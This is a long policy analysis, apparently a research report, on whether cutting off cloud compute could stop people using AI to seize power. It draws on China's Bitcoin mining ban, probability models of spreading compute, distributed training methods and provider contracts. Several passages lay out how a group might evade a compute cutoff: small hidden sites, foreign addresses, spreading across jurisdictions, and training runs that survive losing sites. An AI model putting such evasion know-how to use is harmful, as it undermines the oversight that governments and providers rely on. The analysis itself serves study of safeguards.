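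The comparison may make a cutoff look more disruptive than it would be, because the drones destroyed equipment and data without warning, whereas a power seeker might expect a cutoff and prepare for it. But even two days offline, as Careem had, could be serious for him. Soldiers and officials who saw his systems stop might conclude that he was losing and withdraw their support before he got the systems working again.

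### Bitcoin miners after China's ban

China's ban on Bitcoin mining forced the country's miners to relocate their machines. The government announced the crackdown in May 2021, and the network's total computing power fell by 38% in June (Rauchs, 2021, *Geographic shift*). The drop roughly matched China's share just beforehand, so Chinese miners seem to have stopped almost all at once.

The network's computing power took about six months to return nearly to its old level, from its low on 27 June 2021 to 21 December, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). By February 2022 it had set a new record. The fall looks much deeper in the daily figures than in the monthly figure of 38%, but the monthly figure is a better guide because analysts infer computing power from how often miners succeed, which varies by chance from day to day.

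Part of the recovery came from moving machines abroad. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of mining processors crossing the border from China. Kazakh mining companies received a great many calls from owners, and investors with no experience of the business offered millions of dollars. The United States gained even more, as its share of the network rose from 16.8% in April to 35.4% in August.

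Many miners probably never left China. The country's reported share of world mining dropped to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22% in September. The Cambridge researchers doubt that anyone could have built so many hidden sites in one month. They think it more likely that miners had carried on secretly, using foreign internet addresses to hide their location. In January 2022, China still had 21% of the network. The network was close to its old size by then, which suggests that mining in China was at more than half its level just before the ban.

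China's government has failed for years to end covert bitcoin mining, even though mining uses a great deal of electricity and the government has exceptional powers of surveillance and control over the electricity supply. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share of the world's bitcoin hashrate at 14.1% in the last quarter of 2025. Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025) reported that the analysis firm CryptoQuant estimated the share at 15% to 20% at about the same time.

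An AI group would find it harder to do what the miners did. The miners owned their machines and could truck them elsewhere, but a group that rents accelerators has to leave them behind. A mining machine can also run on its own almost anywhere with electricity and a basic internet connection. Cambridge's researchers say miners stayed hidden mainly by using small, scattered sites and off-grid power. Large training runs cannot work that way. Inference is less demanding because a single copy of a large model needs only a couple of servers. A ban would therefore probably miss some small AI operations too.

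The six-month recovery was also that of the network as a whole, not of the miners who had to move. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) explains that when some miners stop, each of the others can expect a larger share of the rewards, which encourages them to add machines. New American machines could therefore make up for Chinese ones that never ran again. A power seeker would get no similar help, because accelerators that other companies install do not replace the ones he lost. The same paper notes that mining could struggle to recover if manufacturers had not yet built enough new equipment. Anyone looking for a large AI cluster in 2026 faces a similar shortage.

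## Does spreading compute across jurisdictions protect a group?

A group that loses its only data center may wait months for replacement accelerators, so it has a reason to use several sites from the start. If the sites are in different countries, no single police force can close them all. But each additional site also needs a host state, an operator, technicians and a bank to handle the bills, and any of these could refuse the business, notice something odd or inform a government. An ordinary company can accept that, but people planning an illegal seizure of power need to keep their plan secret, and each new site gives more people a chance to discover it.

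### A small model of backup and exposure

Simple arithmetic helps to compare the two effects. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, since nobody has the data to estimate them.

Suppose a group needs its compute for a fixed period, and each site has a 0.3 chance of a cutoff during that time. If the cutoffs are independent of each other:

One site survives: 1 − 0.3 = 0.7

At least one of three survives: 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973

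At least two of three survive: 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

All three survive: 0.7³ = 0.343

A group with three sites is much safer than a group with a single site if it can manage with any one of the three, but much less safe if it needs them all.

Now add a 0.2 chance that one authority cuts off every site at once, and a 0.15 chance that each host exposes the plan, which ends it everywhere. If S is the chance that enough sites survive their separate risks, the chance that a group with n sites keeps its compute is:

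(1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.15)ⁿ × S

| Arrangement | No cut by a common authority | No exposure | Enough sites survive (S) | Group keeps its compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 0.8 | 0.850 | 0.700 | 0.476 |
| Three sites, any one is enough | 0.8 | 0.614 | 0.973 | 0.478 |
| Three sites, two needed | 0.8 | 0.614 | 0.784 | 0.385 |

With these numbers, a group gains almost nothing by going from one site to three, even if it needs only one of them. If it had two sites and needed only one, it would do a little better, at 0.526. The second site adds much more security than the third, but each adds the same risk of exposure.

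The comparison depends mostly on the risk of exposure. At a risk of 0.05 per host, one site would give 0.532, and three sites, any one of which is enough, would give 0.667. At 0.30, the figures would fall to 0.392 and 0.267, so spreading would leave the group much worse off. The two arrangements break even at about 0.15, which is why the table shows a near tie. A ruler who uses AI openly in his ministries has less to hide than an outside group, so his risk would be lower. Exposure can also come too late to matter, or a government may learn of a plot and do nothing.

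The 0.2 chance of a common cut reduces every row equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. But it caps a group's chance of keeping its compute at 0.8, however many sites the group adds, as long as one authority can reach them all.

Assuming that hosts act independently overstates how well spreading compute protects the group. When one host cuts off a customer, the others are likely to ask why. If the first host acts with probability 0.3, the second then follows with probability 0.6, and the third with probability 0.8, the group's chance of losing all three is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.144. That is about five times the 0.027 chance if each acted independently with probability 0.3.

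A group also counts as safe in the model when it may have lost most of its machines. If 10,000 H100s are divided equally among three sites, a single surviving site holds a third of them, enough for about 200 copies of a trillion-parameter model instead of 625. Spreading does not increase the capacity a group can expect to keep. Before the two added risks are included, the group keeps an average of 70% of its capacity with either one site or three. Once they are included, it keeps an average of 48% with one site and 34% with three. For each site to be able to do all the work alone, the group would have to rent three times as many chips, which are scarce.

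### Causes that reach every site at once

A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several supposedly independent backups. The Iranian attacks on Amazon's sites in the UAE and Bahrain caused one across a national border, as Fortune (2026) reported. Customers with backups in both countries had prepared for a fire or a power cut at one site, but the same war hit sites in both countries.

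The sites also had the same American owner, which helps explain why Iran attacked them. Iranian state television said the attack was meant to identify the centers' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The German broadcaster DW reported that Iran also aimed at local offices and data centers of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. A site's military risk, like its legal risk, can therefore depend on who operates it.

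American law creates a similar link between sites in countries that have little else in common. Richardson and colleagues found 26 countries where US companies accounted for all the data center investment they could tie to an American or Chinese operator. Chinese companies accounted for all of it in eight. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had operators from both. So a customer could spread its work over many countries and still be within reach of US orders.

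Data centers in different jurisdictions can also depend on the same supply of new chips, though cutting off that supply takes effect more slowly. Microsoft had installed the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE before September 2025, according to Informa Connect, a company that runs business conferences. A US export licence that month allowed it to add the equivalent of 60,400 more. Roughly three quarters of the planned total therefore depended on one US licensing decision. Dividing the machines among more buildings or customers would not have changed that, and the US rule of November 2026 counts linked data centers together.

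Software shared across regions can fail, or carry out an order, everywhere within minutes. On 12 June 2025, a faulty policy change at Google Cloud spread to its regions worldwide within seconds and crashed the software that checks customers' requests. Many services stopped responding for hours, although most machines that were already running kept running. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access to its newest models in every region, which took one evening.

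Dependence on dollar payments is easier to overlook. Many providers bill in dollars, and dollar payments usually pass through banks that must obey US sanctions. If a bank froze the group's account, the group would miss payments to each provider, and standard cloud contracts let providers suspend customers for non-payment. Providers in countries with no common policy could then all suspend the group within weeks, without coordinating.

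A group's own staff can also expose all its sites at once. The few engineers who keep three sites working together know about all three, so one who changes sides can lead investigators to every site.

### Combining American and Chinese suppliers

In the model, only suppliers that no single government controls would lift the ceiling. Buying from two chipmakers is not enough if the same government controls both. According to SemiAnalysis, Saudi Arabia's Humain planned to install 500 megawatts of AMD equipment and 500 megawatts of Nvidia's over five years. Using both suppliers protects Humain if one has a faulty product or a long queue, but both are American, so the US government could withhold chips from the whole project.

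Besides the United States, only China has large industries of its own in AI chips, cloud services and models. A data center with a Chinese operator, Huawei accelerators and a Chinese model could keep working if Washington ordered every American company to withdraw. Washington would also find it harder to block payments in yuan through Chinese banks.

The model gives a rough idea of how much this could help. Take a group with two sites that needs only one. If both rely on American suppliers, its chance of keeping its compute is 0.526, as above. Now suppose that one site relies on American suppliers and the other on Chinese ones, and that each government has an independent 0.2 chance of cutting off everything it controls:

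Each site survives: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

At least one survives: 1 − 0.44² = 0.806

At least one survives and neither host exposes the plan: 0.806 × 0.85² = 0.583

The gain of about six percentage points disappears if the risk of exposure rises from 0.15 to 0.19 per host, which could easily happen. American and Chinese intelligence agencies watch each other's technology companies closely, and either government might benefit from revealing a plot that relied on its rival. Richardson and colleagues note that China, like the United States, has laws compelling its companies to hand over data wherever they store it, so a group that added a Chinese provider would give a second powerful government a way to examine its data.

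The group would also get less computing from the same number of Chinese chips. By Garcia Herrero's estimate, a site using Chinese accelerators would have between a quarter and a little under half the speed of an American site with the same number of H100s. If the American site failed, the group would keep less than a third of its combined capacity.

Keeping the software compatible with both sites would take ongoing work. The group would have to maintain two versions, find engineers who know each, and check that the answers are equally reliable. Models are less of a problem, because a downloadable Chinese model can also run on American chips.

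The largest risk of adding a Chinese supplier may be losing American supply. Reuters reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other US technology. A government that accepted those terms and then bought a Chinese backup could cause the cutoff it wanted to insure against. A country that cannot get many American chips anyway has less access to lose, but it would again depend on one main supplier, and Beijing would set the limit on its supply.

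Combining the two could still make sense for a large state that both powers want as a partner. Each power might be slower to act because it would not want to drive the state to the other. That protection comes more from the state's importance than from the number of its data centers, and a private group would not have it.

### Why running a model is easier to spread than training one

How far a group can spread its work also depends on how often the machines have to exchange data. Inference needs very little exchange, because each copy of a trillion-parameter model occupies about two servers and can run independently. AI companies already run copies in many regions and send each request to a site with spare capacity. A message takes a fraction of a second to cross an ocean and return, which is short compared with the time a model spends on a long task. When one site closes, the group loses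 only that site's share of the work, provided the other sites have up-to-date records.

Researchers have even divided a single copy of a model among machines joined by slow internet links, though a customer that can rent whole servers doesn't need to do this. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) treats the traffic between such machines as the central design problem.

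In ordinary training, by contrast, all the chips work on one set of weights. Each group of chips processes part of a batch of text and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then average their results, update the weights and begin the next batch. This cycle may take only a few seconds and repeats hundreds of thousands of times. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, describes links that carry hundreds of gigabytes a second inside a server and tens between servers, and says that large runs are normally designed for uniform chips and a stable pool of hardware owned by one operator.

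An ordinary connection between countries is far slower. If a trillion-parameter model needs two bytes per parameter for each exchange, sending the data once over a 10-gigabit link takes:

16 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 1,600 seconds

That means waiting about 27 minutes after a few seconds of work. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that ordinary training of a 671-billion-parameter model over a 60-megabit-per-second home connection would take 5,000 years.

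### Training across distant data centers

Engineers can get around the delay by building much faster links or by exchanging data less often. In 2025, Nvidia tried the first on a 340-billion-parameter model, using 3,072 GPUs divided between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers apart. The chips at each site combined their results before the two sites exchanged them, which reduced traffic on the long link. Training ran at over 96% of its speed in a single data center.

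Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* modelled a far larger version, with 10 gigawatts of chips at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Training would take at most 5% longer than at one site, and the network would add less than 1% to construction costs. But neighbouring sites would need a connection of 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. That is also 15 times the capacity of Microsoft's AI network, which is 400 terabits a second according to a Microsoft statement collected by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood.

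Epoch AI's plan is affordable on land in one country. Repeating it across an ocean would take dozens of new cables, and every country where they came ashore could refuse a permit. Epoch AI lists extra points of failure and differing local permit rules among the plan's disadvantages even within the United States, and it expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the electricity.

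The other approach began with a method called DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each site starts with the same weights, W, and trains alone for many steps, ending with its own version, Wₘ. A coordinator then averages the changes over all M sites:

Average change = (1/M) × Σ (W − Wₘ)

It uses this average and part of the previous adjustments to update the shared weights, and every site continues from there. Exchanging data once every 500 steps instead of every step cuts total traffic by a factor of 500. The model loses some quality because the sites' copies diverge between exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that using eight sites instead of one reduces quality as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5.

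*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that reduces that loss and copes better with failures. It divides the weights into 24 parts and sends one part at each step while training continues. The team trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips spread across the United States, connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second (Google DeepMind, 2026). Training ran at about the speed of the same method in one data center, while ordinary training over the same links was 10 to 20 times slower. The team calls the comparison with ordinary training somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large ordinary run would have reserved faster links.

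In separate tests on models of up to 9 billion parameters, the new method roughly matched ordinary training on text and scored one or two points lower on images. Nobody has published a comparison using models near the size of the leading ones.

Others have trained larger models with less convincing results. In his newsletter *Import AI 418*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) describes DiLoCoX, a system that trained a 107-billion-parameter model over one-gigabit-per-second links. 0G, a company that promotes decentralised AI, acknowledges that this was a short trial on simulated links. 0G also describes Covenant-72B, which more than 70 independent contributors trained together.

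| Test | Parameters | Sites and links | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2025 | 340 billion | Two sites 1,000 km apart | Over 96% of single-site speed | Both sites in Oracle's cloud |
| DiLoCoX, 2025 | 107 billion | Simulated links of 1 gigabit a second | 357 times faster than the usual method on such links | Only 4,000 training steps |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | More than 70 contributors | 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | Leading models passed 86% in 2023 |
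| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 12 billion | Four US regions, 2 to 5 gigabits a second | About single-site speed | All chips and sites under Google's control |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* also changes how a cutoff would affect a training run. Normally, a fault in one group of chips stops all the others. In the new system, the coordinator leaves out a group that fails to report, and the rest carry on. Douillard and colleagues simulated frequent failures among 1.2 million chips. With eight groups, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could shrink and continue after a fault. A run across eight sites could lose one and continue at about seven eighths of its speed. In the simulation, failed chips came back after repairs, but chips lost to a legal order might not.

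Bandwidth is unlikely to prevent such a run from crossing borders. The team calculated that training a 5-billion-parameter model at eight sites, with five seconds per step, would take 0.68 gigabits a second to keep the chips busy 95% of the time. If the requirement grows in proportion to the model's size, a trillion-parameter model would need about 136 gigabits a second, a tiny fraction of what one modern submarine cable carries.

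Some newer kinds of training are even easier to divide. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Making the attempts is a form of inference. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines helped train a 32-billion-parameter model this way in the INTELLECT-2 project, and the machines making attempts used four times as much compute as those adjusting the weights.

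Assembling enough chips under one plan remains difficult. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training that one organisation coordinates across distant sites from training to which many parties contribute machines. Projects of the second kind had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expected them not to catch up this decade, although their compute was growing about 20-fold a year. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports models of 7 and 9 billion parameters that match centrally trained ones. This is good evidence for the method, but these models are far smaller than the largest systems.

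A power seeker would more likely want the first kind, with one organisation in charge. The strongest results for that kind come from sites that have the same American operator, use similar chips and are in one country. Douillard and colleagues mixed two kinds of chip, but Google designed both and wrote their software. This uniformity makes training across distant sites efficient, but it also lets one company or government stop all of it.

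### Several sites inside one state

Spreading compute can help even within one country, as the UAE's plans for its AI campus illustrate. Four people familiar with the project told Reuters that the single site in Abu Dhabi would probably become a network of sites around the country. The rethink followed the Iranian attacks on Amazon. In April, Iran's armed forces had also released a video with a map of the campus, which is near an air base that hosts American troops.

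The first phase would go ahead on the existing site with more protection. Officials were considering air defences, underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling. They might also put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and northeast. Reuters could not establish how close they were to a final plan. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

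Spreading the machines across many sites is a sensible defense against missiles, because an attacker would have to find and hit many targets, and one successful strike would destroy a smaller share of the machines. The sites would still share some physical risks. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the full project could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. If the new sites drew on the same national grid, a serious grid failure could affect them all.

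The new layout would add almost no protection against a legal order. Emirati police could enter every site, and the government could order the electricity cut at each one. An American company renting space at five sites would depend on the Emirati authorities as much as if it rented at one. The sites would also still need American chips and, mostly, American operators. In The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, Winston Ma, a professor at New York University, said that Gulf projects risk becoming "high-tech real estate with empty servers" without long-term commitments from Western hyperscalers and clear alignment with US rules.

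The UAE's own rulers would gain more from spreading compute than their tenants would, because they do not have to fear their own police and extra sites at home add no foreign hosts who might expose them. In the model, three sites under a single host, any one of which is enough, would give a 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.973 = 0.662 chance of keeping compute, if the separate risks to each site were physical ones such as missiles and fires. With three foreign hosts, the chance is 0.478.

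Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported that investors and analysts expected businesses to store data in more places, which would benefit Europe, and expected the UAE to seek sites abroad. Those sites would be safer from Iranian drones, but an Emirati ruler who used them would be subject to another state's police and courts, like any other foreign tenant.

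## Which power seekers are hardest to cut off?

A ruler who rents machines abroad gives another government a way to switch them off, but that government may never use it. A switch restrains a power seeker only if someone outside their group controls it, learns of the plan in time, is willing to act, and finds people who will carry out the order. If each of these four conditions had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, a cutoff would work only 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

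The table gives rough judgments of how the conditions apply to five cases. The hardest person to cut off is a head of government whose country's laws bind the cloud companies, above all a US president.

| Power seeker | Who outside the group holds a switch? | Would they learn in time? | Would they be willing? | Would anyone obey them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president | The companies and courts; Congress and the states to a small extent | Probably, since much would happen in public | Some would, slowly | Doubtful if the president orders the opposite |
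| Head of a company that owns its data centers | The state | Mainly if an insider talks | Yes, once convinced | Yes |
| Head of an AI company that rents | Cloud providers and the state | Mainly if an insider talks | The state would; providers have money at stake | Yes |
| Foreign ruler who hosts the compute | US operators and Washington, unless the site is disconnected | Perhaps, through intelligence agencies | Depends on what else Washington wants from him | Yes, outside his territory |
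| Outside group that rents | Every provider and government involved | Only if its accounts stand out | Yes | Yes |

### A head of government who controls the switch

If a US president used AI to dismantle the checks on his power, the agencies that issue cutoff orders would be working for him. A court could still order federal departments to stop using a system illegally, or order a company to stop running it, but somebody would first have to sue and show that the system had harmed them.

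The courts have stopped a president from taking over an industry. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman had his commerce secretary seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners obeyed and sued. A district judge ruled against Truman three weeks after the seizure, the Supreme Court upheld the ruling five weeks later, and Truman returned the mills. But that outcome depended on his willingness to obey, because the marshals who enforce federal court orders belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the president.

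A legislature can act quickly if its members can meet. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within three hours, enough members had got inside to vote to end martial law, and he lifted it before dawn. South Korea's constitution requires the president to end martial law when the assembly demands it. The US Congress has no equivalent power, because since 1985 it has been able to end a national emergency only by passing a measure that the president can veto. Donald Trump vetoed one in March 2019, and the House failed to override the veto.

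American states regulate electricity, land use and pollution, so a governor could obstruct a data center, but local resistance has a poor record. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes the case of Saline township in Michigan, where officials voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the town of 3,000 people, which settled and let the project go ahead. The Trump administration has also signalled that it would override states' objections and build on federal land. Even if a state closed a site, it would stop only the work done there, and inference can move to another state.

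Providers could still cut off a president, but executives who remember what happened after the attacks of September 2001 would expect obeying him to be safer than defying him. President George W. Bush had the National Security Agency monitor some communications without the usual court orders, and several large phone companies helped. Qwest refused to hand over customers' call records, according to its former chief executive's lawyer. In 2008, Congress granted immunity from lawsuits to the companies that had helped.

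A judge might also order a provider's staff to stop a department's AI while the White House orders them to keep it running. The staff would probably pass both orders to the company's lawyers. The AI would keep running while the lawyers argued, because someone has to act to shut it down, so the delay would favour whoever was already using it.

A president could also reduce his dependence on any one company. In June 2026, the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", as Fortune (2026) reported. Using several providers is sensible for an army that obeys the law, but it would also help a president who expected some companies to refuse an illegal order. Some military and intelligence systems run in disconnected data centers, so a company can't cut them off remotely.

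### Leaders who own their data centers

No cloud provider can suspend the leaders of a hyperscaler, because their company owns the machines. The state can still close their sites or have a judge freeze the company's bank accounts. Private parties can also try to close a site through the courts. In July 2026, plaintiffs asked a court to shut down the gas turbines powering SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center, arguing that the turbines lacked permits, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险*. The report described a shutdown order as likely, perhaps with some time to comply.

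The state would find it harder to learn of the plan. A company that uses its own machines doesn't have to explain its workload to a supplier, and its leaders can limit which employees see it. Forethought therefore wants AI companies' security to stop senior executives as well as thieves, so that a chief executive couldn't secretly use a model with its usual restrictions removed. Until companies adopt such measures, the state would depend on an engineer noticing something and reporting it.

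A board of directors may lack the power to remove a leader. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders cannot outvote him. Even a board with clear legal authority may fail to enforce its decision. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, and he returned within five days. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Microsoft, which was also OpenAI's main supplier of compute, sided with Altman.

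Altman needed his employees' support. A leader who had replaced most of his engineers with AI would not need that support, and the remaining engineers could do less damage by walking out. To stop him, the board or the police would have to take physical control of the machines.

A hyperscaler's leaders could also make counterthreats. Since 2022, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a contract to supply cloud computing to the US armed forces. If police raided one of these companies, public agencies might still need the same staff and machines the next day. The state would still win a long contest, since it has the police and the courts, but its officials would have to plan how to keep essential services running, which could take days.

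### How much cloud providers depend on AI companies

An AI company that rents its compute has suppliers who could stop it within minutes, but whether they would be willing depends partly on how much money they would lose. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $1.57 trillion of signed contracts for AI computing power, though some of the amounts are only upper limits. OpenAI accounts for $730.4 billion of the total, Anthropic for $671.5 billion, and Microsoft, the next largest buyer, for $70.9 billion.

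Anthropic's filings in October and November 2026 for its planned stock market listing give more detail. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments that Anthropic owes its three main cloud providers. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments with each supplier's revenue. Oracle's total order backlog is $664 billion (Mark, 2026, *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business*).

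| Supplier | Contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic | Importance to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion, all from OpenAI | Equal to about 45% of its order backlog |
| Microsoft | $250 billion from OpenAI and at least $44.9 billion from Anthropic | OpenAI brought in about 11% of its latest quarterly revenue |
| Amazon | $248 billion from the two together | Anthropic's yearly commitment equals 1.5% of its revenue |
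| Google | At least $121.3 billion from Anthropic | Yearly commitment equals 4.1% of its parent company's revenue |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion from Anthropic | Yearly commitment equals 63% of its revenue |

Oracle would find it very hard to give up OpenAI because it is building data centers for this one customer on a scale that few others could afford to take over. Microsoft is less exposed and would survive losing OpenAI, though it would lose a great deal of future business. OpenAI brought it $10 billion of revenue between July and September 2026, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). OpenAI's $250 billion commitment, some of which it has already spent, equals about 37% of the $677 billion backlog reported in Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*.

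Amazon depends on Anthropic more than its sales figures suggest, because it also holds Anthropic shares and convertible notes. It values these at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. A cutoff that ruined Anthropic would destroy much of that value. After Anthropic's listing, Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*.

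Those shares generally carry no votes, so Amazon and Google cannot use them to replace Anthropic's leaders. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a trust that elects a majority of the directors and whose members have no financial interest in the company. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The trust, which can replace directors but doesn't run the machines, is therefore the main body that could stop Anthropic's leaders from inside the company.

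Two suppliers, Google and Amazon, could also put pressure on Anthropic by withholding money. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes up to $20 billion of further financing from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Google can defer the part that depends on revenue targets, and Amazon's money becomes available as Amazon and Anthropic reach targets for computing capacity. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that Anthropic had used $126.8 billion of capital and had not yet generated positive cumulative free cash flow. However, withholding money would take months to stop a model from running.

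Investors already treat the suppliers and the AI companies as financially linked. On 8 October 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearer $50 billion than the $70 billion investors had been discussing. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's 6%, but cautions that the timing does not prove the cause. A supplier that cut off OpenAI completely should expect its shares to fall much further.

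Scarcity of compute, however, makes a customer easier to cut off, because the provider can quickly rent the recovered machines to someone else. In June, the US securities regulator asked SpaceX why it had not published its agreements with Anthropic. SpaceX replied that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence on Anthropic, because a company must publish contracts on which its business substantially depends. Anthropic has since become a much larger customer. Bloomberg has identified it as the unnamed buyer that supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter.

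A mistaken cutoff could be very expensive for a cloud provider. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts even if it doesn't use their machines, and it can leave those contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach. A supplier that suspended Anthropic without good grounds might commit such a breach and lose a contract worth tens of billions of dollars. Its lawyers would want strong evidence first, which outsiders rarely have in the early stages of a plot.

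Each supplier might also wait for another to act. Anthropic rents from at least four large providers, so if only one cut the company off, that provider would lose money while the others kept most of Anthropic's AI running. A government order to all of them would remove the reason to wait and give each one a legal defence. The head of an AI company that rents compute is therefore in more danger from the government than from suppliers acting on their own.

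### Reserved rights to take compute back

SpaceX has come closest to publicly claiming a right to cut off an AI company for political or moral reasons. In May 2026, Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX "reserves the right" to take its machines back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The companies' press release did not mention this right, and Fortune (2026) could not tell whether the contract included it.

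The published terms are more ordinary. When the deal became public in May, either company could end it with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The companies later enlarged the deal and postponed the first date for giving notice to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other, so the earliest exits are in April and May 2027. Musk said the short term was SpaceX's idea. SpaceX might need the machines back if compute became "super tight", but it would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp", according to Parameter.

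Cutting off compute with ninety days' notice is a poor way to stop a plot, because the plotters learn when they will lose their machines and have three months to replace them or act first. A right to reclaim compute over harm to humanity would work faster, if such a right exists and takes effect at once. But Musk could not judge that harm neutrally, because SpaceX sells AI models that compete with Anthropic's.

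Nobody outside the companies can tell whether Google, Amazon or Microsoft has a similar right. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists the 33 exhibits filed with Anthropic's prospectus and describes none of them as a cloud service contract. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did publish. OpenAI has made no such filing, and AIStockWire found no public cancellation terms for $688 billion of its contracts. Clauses on misuse can deter only people who know about them. Publishing these clauses, without the prices, would show an AI company's leaders and staff what its suppliers had promised to do.

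### Foreign rulers and small renters

An American operator can lock a foreign ruler out of the machines he hosts, unless the ruler has a disconnected site and his own technicians. But an operator with hundreds of employees in the country would want to get them out first, and their departure would warn him.

A foreign provider can leave a country after a coup without depriving the new rulers of its service. Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 and soon ordered phone companies to block social media. Telenor, a Norwegian company with millions of customers there, obeyed. It later decided to sell its Myanmar business, saying that staying would have meant activating surveillance equipment in breach of its principles. The sale went through in March 2022, and the network kept running under new owners. An AI operator could do more by keeping its model's weights and no longer supplying its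 software, but only if its contract and technical design let it leave without handing them over.

If a provider recognised an outside group renting under false names, it would close the group's accounts, and no one would have much reason to object. But such a group is hard to recognise, because one that needs only a few dozen copies of a model looks like any of thousands of small companies. Banks have faced the same problem. US law requires them to report cash transactions above $10,000, and since 1986 it has been a crime to split deposits to avoid the report. Cloud rules could take a similar approach by having providers warn each other about accounts that seem to belong together. Wider sharing would expose more innocent customers' business, so the rules would need to limit who could see the records.

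Staying small limits what the group can do, since a few dozen copies could not administer a country. Hacking is the main exception. Forethought describes a future in which armies use fully autonomous weapons and a group with superior AI takes control of enough of them to seize power. Once it had found a way in, such a group might need relatively little compute, and only for a short time, so a provider that noticed the accounts a week later would be too late to stop it.

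### Seizures of power with no clear moment to act

A cutoff depends on somebody recognising an attempt to seize power, and a head of government who moves gradually may never do anything that justifies switching off his machines. Forethought imagines a popular president who fills the government with AI systems trained to put his directives first. Officials resign and journalists protest, but the courts allow it. A provider that cut him off at that point would be overruling an elected leader and the judges. Ten years later it might have better reasons to cut him off, but by then the same systems could be paying pensions and running hospitals, so a cutoff would do more harm.

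Hungary shows how slowly outsiders can respond, even without AI. Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in parliament in April 2010 and used it to pass a new constitution, change the election rules and force many senior judges into retirement. Other EU governments could read every law and had a legal means of responding. But the European Parliament did not ask them to begin the EU's formal procedure against Hungary until September 2018, and they first froze part of Hungary's funding in December 2022. They were unwilling to act sooner, partly because the strongest penalty needed the agreement of every other member.

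Writing down the triggers in advance is of limited help. The African Union's charter on democracy lists both military coups and constitutional changes that prevent a democratic transfer of power as grounds for sanctions. The Union has repeatedly suspended countries after coups, but it has hardly ever acted against the several presidents who rewrote constitutions to stay in office. Some of its member governments have made similar changes themselves.

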